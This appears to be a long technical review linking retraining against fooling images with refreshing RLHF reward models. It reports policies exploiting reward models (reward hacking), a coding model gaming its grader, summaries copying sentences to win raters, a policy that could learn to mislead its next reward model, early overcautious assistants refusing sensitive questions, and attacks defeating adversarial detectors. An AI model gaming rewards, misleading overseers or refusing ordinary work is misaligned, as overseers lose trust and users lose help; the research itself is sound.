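In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) ran something close to one round of the 2015 loop, using adversarial examples instead of fooling images. They made adversarial examples for a trained network, put them in an extra "outlier" class, and trained a new network with one adversarial example for every two ordinary ones. They argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the data a network has learned, so a network should be able to recognize them. If so, there would be no need for an endless cycle of new attacks and defenses.

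They attacked the new network again with the same methods that had produced its training examples. On handwritten digits, it detected nearly all the FGSM images and most of those from a second attack, which changes a small number of influential pixels. Adding the extra class reduced accuracy only slightly.

But the protection depended on which attack the network had trained on. A network trained only on the few-pixel attack also caught most FGSM images, but one trained only on FGSM missed about nine in ten of the few-pixel images. A network with an outlier class can therefore learn to recognize one attack's images without learning what adversarial examples have in common.

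In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested this detector and nine others. They distinguished between attackers who don't know that a detector exists and attackers who know exactly how it works. On digits, the outlier class caught nearly all the images that the first kind of attacker made for the undefended network, even though the attack was stronger than those Grosse and colleagues had used.

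When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than before. The outlier class did worse on CIFAR-10, where it could not reliably catch even images made for the undefended network without also rejecting many ordinary photographs. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the result in a note to their paper and add that such attacks take more computation.

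All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Carlini and Wagner also warn that the most obvious way to design such an attack can fail, making a defense look much stronger than it is. The same caution applies to the 2015 result on photographs, because the team reran only one kind of search.

### Searching again at every training step

In the 2015 loop, each network trained on a fixed set of fooling images, and nobody looked for new mistakes until training was over.

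Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it, moves the search inside training. For every small batch of images, the program attacks the network as it currently is, updates the weights on the results, and then discards those altered images. Memorizing them is little use, because the next attack will look for whatever mistakes remain. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

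$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, and *L* the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong. The attack chooses the change $\delta$ from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as changes of at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the highest loss within *S* is low for an image, no change in *S* can fool the network on it.

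A program can only approximate the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of gradient ascent per image on MNIST, so training took roughly 40 times as much computation. The resulting network correctly labeled 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used the network's own weights. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 87.3% on clean photographs and 45.8% under attack.

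Searching at every training step is not enough if the search is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM and allowed large changes to the images, the network learned to handle FGSM images but had no resistance to images found by longer searches. The network also needs enough capacity. Very small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class. This might be relevant to the 2015 digit network, which was also small, although it had a different task.

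All these images started from photographs or digits. Hein and colleagues applied the same idea to noise, a closer test of a defense against fooling images. They filled half of every training batch with new noise images and trained the network to spread its confidence on them evenly over all the classes. One version used the noise unchanged, while the other searched for the most confidently classified image within 0.3 of each noise image and trained on that.

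The table shows the networks' average confidence in their top class. The search in the last four columns ran for 200 steps, compared with 40 in training. Confidence spread evenly over all classes would be 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 10% on the other datasets.

| Training | Plain noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise after search, CIFAR-10 | Noise after search, SVHN | Noise after search, CIFAR-100 | Noise after search, MNIST |
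|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With plain noise | 10.0% | 98.5% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 10.2% |
| With noise after search | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 1.3% | 16.2% |

Both defenses used new noise at every step, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the search. Without the search, the color-image networks learned to give low confidence on noise but still gave almost full confidence on images close to it. On MNIST, noise was enough without the search, and Hein and colleagues don't explain why. Neither defense reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

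This is a clear improvement on retraining once per round, but the comparison isn't exact. The 2015 search could produce any image a CPPN can draw, whereas this one was limited to images close to noise.

### How far does the protection reach?

The low confidences in the last row hold for the region that the search covered in training. Hein and colleagues also ran their brightened-noise test, which falls outside that region. The networks trained with the search still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images for SVHN, 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and none for MNIST or CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks had given high confidence to nearly all such images, so the protection extended beyond the training region, but unevenly.

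The improvement did not extend to unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the search had an average confidence of 76.4%, the same as the ordinary network's. On images of house numbers, which look less like CIFAR-10 photographs, training with the search lowered average confidence from 80.0% to 26.3%.

*ATOM* (2020) reports a test of the same method with unrelated photographs in place of noise. The researchers set a threshold that accepted 95% of real CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. The network accepted 10.7% of unaltered unfamiliar images, 17.1% after an attack that made small changes to the pixels, and 53.9% after an attack that used image corruptions. The researchers' own method, which selects training examples from a large pool of unrelated images, also accepted more images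 under attack, but its rates were lower, at 4.1%, 7.5% and 16.2% respectively.

Mądry and colleagues have some evidence that their protection holds against more than one search. They attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But the protection applies only to the changes allowed in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack passed the training limit of 0.3 per pixel.

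Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same network with other kinds of change. When they could alter each pixel by any amount, they typically needed to alter only four to fool it, compared with nine for an ordinary network. Training against small changes to every pixel had apparently made the network more vulnerable to large changes in a few.

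They also searched for fooling images by starting from noise and using gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence in a chosen digit. The network assigned more than 90% confidence to images that people could not recognize. It had become much harder to fool with slightly altered digits, but its training had never included images without a digit.

The classifier that Schott and colleagues designed did not give such high confidence to noise-like images in the same test. It has a separate generative model for each digit and measures how well each model can account for an image. Before dividing by the total, as softmax does, it adds a constant to every class's value. Suppose one of ten classes has a value of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.0001, because none of the models accounts for the image well. Ordinary division would give the top class

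$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 9 \times 0.0001} = 91.7\%.$$

With a constant of 1, it gets

$$\frac{1.01}{1.01 + 9 \times 1.0001} = 10.1\%.$$

The same change to ordinary networks had no effect on fooling images, so the generative models seem essential. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier should be less confident about improbable images.

Schott and colleagues also derived a guarantee that does not depend on the attack used. On average, an attacker must alter an image of a digit by a distance of at least 0.69 to change its label, equivalent to brightening one black pixel to 69% of full white. The guarantee assumes that their program finds the best match between each generative model and the image. It covers only adversarial examples, so the evidence on fooling images still comes from one kind of search. The method also scaled poorly, reaching only 54% accuracy in an early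 test on CIFAR-10.

### Fooling images for CLIP

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, so it can sort images into any classes a user can describe. A perfect match would score 1, but a photograph and a well-fitting caption usually score only about 0.3.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that score highly with many captions. One image that looks like noise scored about 0.54 with the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Another, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes.

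They link the problem to the way CLIP compares images with text. CLIP converts each into a list of numbers representing a direction, and measures how closely the directions match. Images and captions end up in separate areas, so even a well-matched photograph stays some distance from its caption. An image unlike any photograph can land closer to many captions than the real photographs do.

Their attempt to fix this with retraining closely resembles the 2015 loop. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet, adding one noise image and one fooling image to every batch of 20. They labeled both "off-manifold", which works like a reject class. After each training step, they ran one step of an evolutionary search to update the fooling image, so it kept adapting to the changing model.

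After one pass of retraining on ImageNet, the model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but the retraining did nothing to suppress new fooling images. When Freiberger and colleagues searched again from scratch, they found an image that scored about as well as real photographs for all the target classes.

Updating the fooling image at every step was therefore not enough. The search was probably too narrow, since it followed one image and always continued from the best version so far. During training, Hein and colleagues searched from many new noise images and took 40 gradient steps each time. CLIP's retraining also used a very low learning rate, which may have left most of the model's other weaknesses in place.

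A different repair worked better and needed no retraining. Freiberger and colleagues measured the average gap between CLIP's representations of images and captions, then shifted the two groups toward each other by an amount small enough to preserve most of the model's accuracy. They tested the repair with two gradient-based searches for fooling images and an evolutionary search that did not need the model's weights. The table shows how many real photographs in the 25 classes each fooling image outscored.

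| Search | Original model | Old image, shifted model | New image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, starting from noise | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Gradients, starting from a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The old images became almost harmless, but the last column is a better measure of the defense. New searches with every method did much worse than on the original model, so the shift worked against more than one generator. The best new image still outscored most real photographs.

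Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect fooling images made by starting from a photograph. It was 99% accurate on a test set split evenly between fooling images and ordinary photographs. They call this an effective way to screen images, but the fooling images in the test came from the same search as those in training, and they report no attack designed to fool CLIP and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated a detector of this kind by attacking it and the classifier together, though with adversarial examples rather than fooling images.

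Newer models of the same general type did not solve the problem by themselves. On BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that match images with text, new fooling images scored well above real photographs. A version of CLIP with an older type of image network did somewhat better, but its fooling images still scored about as high as real photographs.

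## How is a reward model refreshed, and which of its steps match the image loop?

Refreshing a reward model follows much the same loop as retraining a classifier on fooling images. Each round takes more work than in the image loop because a person or another model has to judge the policy's answers. In most other respects refreshing is easier, mainly because the reward model only has to score its own policy's answers correctly.

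### One refresh cycle

A typical round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. A person, or another model, picks the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train the reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's scores, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The new policy then generates the answers for the next round. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running this loop with open models, the two answers can come from different versions of the policy.

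Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess use a similar idea, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

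This is softmax with two outputs. When the rater prefers A, the loss for that pair is $-\log P(A \succ B)$, and training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. Answer A gives three short steps, and answer B pads the same steps out to four paragraphs. The reward model has learned to favor length, so it scores A at 1.0 and B at 2.0. It therefore predicts that a rater will prefer A with a probability of only

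$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.0 - 2.0)}} = 26.9\%.$$

If the rater prefers A anyway, the loss is −log 0.269, or 1.31. Training on the pair pushes A's score up and B's down. If the scores become 1.8 and 1.3, the predicted probability rises to 62.2% and the loss falls to 0.47. Scores of 11.8 and 11.3 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

For step 4, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the policy this reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

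$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, $\rho$ is the probability that the starting policy gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm averages out to the KL divergence. The policy that earns the most reward under this rule is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

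Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. With $\beta$ = 0.1, one of the values Ziegler and colleagues used, if one answer scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Scores on the starting policy's answers had a standard deviation of one point, so a modest scoring mistake can turn a rare kind of answer into the usual one. In a test with a known reward, their policies fell well short of this optimum after the usual amount of training.

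The formula has the same form as Tu's rule for drawing new negatives. It also has the same limitation, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

### Why a frozen reward model becomes unreliable

A reward model learns from the answers that raters saw. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives a simple example, using a reward fitted to human-written answers instead of comparisons. The researchers based the reward on eight features of the text, including its length, then froze it and trained a small language model against it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), moving away from the human examples. Refitting the reward during the policy's training suppressed this growth.

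Optimization also pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, where the reward model has had the least training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first comparisons come from the initial policy, whose answers mostly deserve low scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second scored the policy lower than the first. The gap may understate the problem, because both models could share the same mistakes.

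*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how reward models aged in Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters compared the chatbots' answers in four batches in late 2024. Each row of the table is a reward model trained on all the comparisons up to that row's date, and the figures show how often it agreed with the raters. Guessing would give 50%.

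| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every model agreed with raters at least 72% of the time on its newest training batch, but at most 61.9% on any later batch. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch with almost no loss on the old ones. When raters chatted with the characters live, the September model did no better than guessing on later batches.

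Similarly, each network in the digit experiment recognized the old fooling images but not the new ones. However, the chatbots' users and prompts may also have changed between batches, so the policy may not account for the whole drop.

### How the practice arose

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. Labeling, reward training and policy training ran at the same time, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behavior.

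The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. A program made the comparisons in these tests, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward, so careless raters can't explain the failure.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a test closer to a re-attack. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from their most successful run, which had received new comparisons throughout, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. It exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

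A reward model could therefore be good enough for the agent it had trained alongside and still fail against a new one. When raters kept giving feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance but no lasting exploitation of the reward model. They compared this to adversarial training, because raters can mark a loophole as bad soon after the agent starts using it.

Ziegler and colleagues made the comparison with language models that summarize text. They collected 60,000 human labels and retrained the reward model 19 times while the first policy was learning, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. A second policy used the same number of labels, all on summaries from the starting model. Raters preferred the first policy's summaries to the second's 65% of the time for news articles and 64% for Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit).

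Refreshing made no real difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style. Even the summary results are uncertain, because separate training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Continuous refreshing also proved hard to manage. A bug in any part could stop the whole system, and the team often discovered poor labeling only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trains and then collecting a new batch of comparisons. This makes the procedure more like the image loop, which runs in separate rounds.

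By 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were updating their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Each time, they trained new models on a mix of new and old comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed raters answers from several versions of the policy at once.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained one policy on each of two sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set came only from their early models. The other was an even mix from early models, refreshed policies, and models that wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so it mattered which answers had been compared.

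*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, describes the same approach on a larger scale. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta advises collecting comparisons from the latest model before each new round, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on new kinds of answers.

The policy also needed some of its older data. Meta trained version 3 only on answers from version 2, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions. The image loop kept its old fooling images for a similar reason.

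### Refreshing in 2025 and 2026

In recent reports, practice varies from regular refreshing to none at all. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of Meta's chatbots and retrained the reward models as new comparisons arrived. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its developers monitored training for answers that got longer without getting better, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as this happened. Attempts to remove the reward model's bias toward longer answers before training had often failed.

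Another model can also supply the labels. *CineEvolve* (2026) trains one model both to plan videos as storyboards and to criticize them. After each round of training on planning, the model produces new storyboards and a separate teacher model identifies their faults. These labeled storyboards refresh a pool of fixed size, whereas the reject class in the image loop grew every round.

Other developers don't refresh their reward models at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a language model against a ready-made reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) family, whose training data combines human labels with labels from language models. The developers subtracted a length penalty from the reward and tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts as a check. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed reward model as normal,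 because it keeps the policy's goal the same during training. This is compatible with refreshing in batches, because the reward model then changes only between rounds.

Cost is one reason to skip refreshing. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons that lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries. He says many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models, so they can't easily tell how often leading laboratories refresh with human judgments.

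### The two loops side by side

| Step | Image loop | Refreshing |
|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | A classifier, with a reject class after the first round | A reward model |
| Searcher | Evolution, which alters images | Reinforcement learning, which alters the policy |
| Found failure | An unrecognizable image that gets high confidence | An answer that scores higher than its quality deserves |
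| Label | "None of these", applied automatically | The better of two answers, chosen by a person or a model |
| Retraining set | Original images and fooling images from all earlier rounds | Usually old comparisons plus new ones |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of networks (15 for digits, 2 for photographs) | A labeling budget, a planned number of versions, or leveling off |

The two loops also differ in when the search should stop. The image search always used its full budget because its purpose was to find failures. Developers training a policy want good answers, so they would rather stop before failures begin.

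Nie and colleagues learned this from version 12 of their chatbot. The reward model scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of overoptimization and aims for about 60%.

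The number of rounds is more often a practical choice. Bai and colleagues proposed repeating the cycle indefinitely, but simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) suggest gains begin to level off after three rounds.

### Which loop has the easier task?

Labeling is harder when refreshing a reward model. The image loop could label thousands of images "none of these" for free, and on digits that label was nearly always right. Human preferences are much less consistent. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four answers, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on cheerful stories and 46% on Reddit summaries. Chance agreement would be 25%.

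Human judgment has an advantage because a rater can recognize a good answer and prefer it, whereas the image loop would have rejected even a convincing image of a 3.

But raters can be fooled too. The summarization policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences, and on Reddit posts raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Refreshing the reward model can't correct this mistake, because the raters will repeat it in every new batch. AI raters are cheaper, but they may have their own weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

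The KL penalty makes refreshing easier by keeping the policy close to answers the reward model has seen, a limit that the image search didn't have. But the penalty may be too weak to matter. Bai and colleagues multiplied the KL divergence by only 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points changes the predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

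A strong penalty also leaves the policy less room to explore, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). In a coding experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to exploit the program that graded its work. A heavier penalty suppressed the exploit but also kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of its level before training. A penalty can also leave failures undiscovered, because raters never see the answers it prevents.

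The biggest advantage of refreshing is that the reward model has to score few inputs correctly. Anyone can send an image to a deployed classifier, so it has to withstand every kind of search for images that fool it. A reward model only has to score the answers its policy gives during training, so its mistakes on other answers do no harm. The *Llama 2* report describes the aim as learning what people prefer among the chat model's own answers, not any model's. Sampling from the current policy also puts the new labels on the kind of answers the reward model has to score.

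This advantage doesn't carry over to other policies. In the Atari experiments, a reward model refreshed throughout one run failed when a new agent trained against it. A ready-made reward model is therefore riskier in principle than one refreshed on the policy's own answers, although in a short training run the policy may never produce the answers that the ready-made model scores wrongly.

Comparisons also make refreshing easier because they teach the reward model what is good as well as what is bad. Training on a comparison raises one answer's score and lowers another's, which gives the policy something to move toward. A reject class can lower the classifier's confidence in a bad "3", but it doesn't teach the classifier what a real 3 looks like.

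To collect data on harmful behavior, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. After the first exchange, the conversations contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, so the data mainly showed what to avoid. Early policies were overcautious on almost any sensitive question and, for example, advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. This resembles a classifier that avoids being fooled by putting too many images in the reject class. The team partly corrected the overcaution by using more prompts about helpfulness in training, and planned to ask raters for the best answer instead.

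Unlike the reject class, comparisons can also miss a fault that both answers share, because they show only which answer is better. In 35% of the safety comparisons for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe, and Meta had raters record this separately. If a policy has started padding every answer, two of its answers may be equally padded, and choosing between them won't reveal the problem. Sampling from both the new model and the previous one, as Meta does, helps because raters can then compare a padded answer with one written before the padding began.

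## Does refreshing the reward model stop the policy from exploiting it?

Refreshing makes a reward model harder to exploit, but experiments have not shown that it stops exploitation. In simulations with four rounds of refreshing, the worst damage disappeared, but a smaller gap between the reward model's scores and true quality remained. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a deliberate attack that stopped working after two rounds of retraining. But in the experiment that most closely matches the results on digits, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model to penalize the bad habits it had encouraged, and a new policy exploited it again, mostly in different ways (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*).

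### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured how exploitation changes from round to round. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the gold reward in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the refreshed reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

In each round of the usual refresh cycle, the team used the gold reward to compare two of the latest policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. They trained every new reward model from the same starting network, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the learned reward and the gold reward. They ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

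The KL penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. A divergence that large means that in a 256-token answer, the longest the policy could write, each token was on average about 2.2 times as likely as it was at the start.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every setting tested.

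Restarting the policy makes the simulation comparable to the re-attacks on images, because each round runs a new search of the same length against a retrained model. On digits, the search reached about the same classifier confidence after fourteen rounds of retraining as after one. But in the simulation, the same amount of optimization did less harm each round.

Average scores can hide mistakes on the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because reinforcement learning selects for them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores. The mismatch shrank while the policy's answers resembled the reward model's training data, then grew as the policy moved away from that data. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first. Each refresh seems to have delayed the point where scores become unreliable, but not eliminated it.

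### Is it better to keep old comparisons?

The team tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. The table describes the fourth round, with the policy restarting from the original model each time.

| Training data | Comparisons used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | No collapse at high divergence, but the lowest gold scores of the three |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better |
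| Everything from all rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 |

The first row is good evidence that fresh answers matter. The reward model in round one also trained on 1,000 comparisons, yet the policy trained against it collapsed. Since the number of comparisons was the same, the difference must come from which answers the gold reward compared. But this setting had only four random seeds.

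The other two rows suggest that keeping old comparisons helps mostly by adding data, since mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total helped only a little. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons all drawn from the original policy, so the study doesn't show how much of the best result a single large batch would have achieved.

Keeping all the earlier training data is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation. Each digit network also trained on the fooling images from every earlier round, and new images still fooled it.

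Another option is to keep the old reward models and combine them. The team tried averaging their scores, averaging their weights, and using the lowest score any of them gave. With 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the data.

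### Can a policy recover from a bad round?

Restarting the policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When the team kept training the previous round's policy, that policy overoptimized again in round two and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, despite a new reward model each round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If nearly all of them share a fault, even an accurate reward model has few good ones to reward. The team also tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. Average results improved steadily, but the most badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

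The image loop did not have this problem, because every search began with new random images and the team needed the old ones only as training data. Developers of language models want to keep the policy, and restarting it each round discards what it had learned. In the simulations, the restarted policies still did best, although the partway method improved with the larger reward model and might catch up over more rounds.

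It is also unclear whether the loop would ever settle. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labeling the new answers and retraining gives back the same reward model. A theorem guarantees steady progress toward such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. With such a weak KL penalty, a tiny change in one answer's score can greatly change how often the best possible policy gives it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

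### Refreshed and frozen reward models compared

The four-round study compares later rounds with the first, but some experiments directly compare a refreshed reward model with a frozen one. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems with known answers. They updated the reward model at every training step, and the resulting policies did better on several mathematics benchmarks than policies trained with a frozen reward model or a rule-based checker. They highlight a small gain of 0.54% in average accuracy for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

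The labels were easy to produce because the math problems had known solutions. For each problem, a simple program searched the policy's answers for one that matched the known solution, and that became the preferred answer. The program misses many correct answers because of their formatting, but in a preliminary test 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right. Another language model then rewrote the preferred answer so that it ended in a wrong result, and this version became the rejected answer.

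The losing answers were therefore not the ones that had exploited the reward model. Hong and colleagues kept the reward model accurate by training it on a steady supply of reliable comparisons, which is a little different from retraining it on failures that have been found. The method needs a known solution for every problem, so it can't be used for most of the answers that people judge in RLHF.

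*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar comparison on real robots. One policy trained with a fixed reward model and another with a reward model that adapted to the robot's latest attempts. With the same amount of data and policy training, the adapted reward model gave better results over successive rounds. This agrees with the early Atari and summarization experiments, in which continuing feedback usually worked better than a single batch collected at the start.

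### Can refreshing make mistakes worse?

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that refreshing a reward model can reinforce its errors, because the policy determines what the next reward model learns from. They treat the repeated retraining as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's answers.

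Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the weights the reward model would have after retraining on that policy's answers. Let *J* be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. A change in the policy affects *J* in two ways:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi^*}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how the score changes with the policy when the reward model is held fixed. Standard reinforcement learning uses only this term. The remaining term measures the policy's indirect effect on the score through retraining. A different policy writes different answers, and retraining on them produces a reward model that gives different scores. Gauthier and colleagues call this effect parameter steering. When training ignores it, the policy can exploit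 errors in the reward model that retraining fails to correct, which they call "alignment collapse".

Their remedy is to add an approximation of the missing term to each answer's score. In the simplest version, with *r* the reward model's score and *U* the answer's true quality, the adjusted score is

$$r - c\,(r - U),$$

where *c* is larger when training on the answer would change its score more. Suppose answer A scores 8 but deserves 5, while answer B scores 7 and deserves 7. Ordinary training favors A. If *c* is 0.5 for both, the adjusted scores are 6.5 for A and 7 for B, so training now favors B.

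This version requires the true quality *U*, which developers don't have. Its success is also less surprising, because with *c* = 0.5 the adjusted score is the average of the reward model's score and *U*. The exact term, however, gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model toward overrating them, as Gauthier and colleagues point out. A policy that followed it exactly might therefore learn to mislead the next reward model.

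If the labels are right, retraining on an overrated answer should lower its score, so the claim that refreshing *reinforces* errors needs a further condition. The paper's informal explanation is that the correction comes too late, because the policy has already moved on to answers that the reward model hasn't learned to score. This would produce a series of new failures, as on digits, but it wouldn't make the old ones worse. For old errors to survive or return, the reward model must be unable to represent the right scores or forget what it learned earlier. The simulations suggest that both can happen.

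### The ten-dimensional simulation

In the main simulation, an "answer" is a list of ten numbers, *y*, and its true quality is

$$U(y) = 10\, e^{-0.2\,\lVert y - y^*\rVert^2}.$$

The best answer, $y^*$, has 2.5 in its first two places and zeros elsewhere. Its quality is 10, and quality falls to 8.2 at a distance of 1 from $y^*$ and 1.7 at a distance of 3. The reward model is a small network with two layers of 32 nodes each. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps, and the reward model then trains on the 50 most recent answers, of which five are new.

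With ordinary refreshing, the policy moved toward the best answer and then drifted away. It reached the best answer almost exactly with the adjusted score, which used the true quality. The results were similar across five random seeds.

Gauthier and colleagues then changed the reward model while keeping ordinary training for the policy. Widening each layer from 32 to 256 nodes largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping every past answer, which would come to 20,000 by the end. Increasing the memory from 1 answer to 500 did not reliably help, even though 500 answers cover the last hundred rounds.

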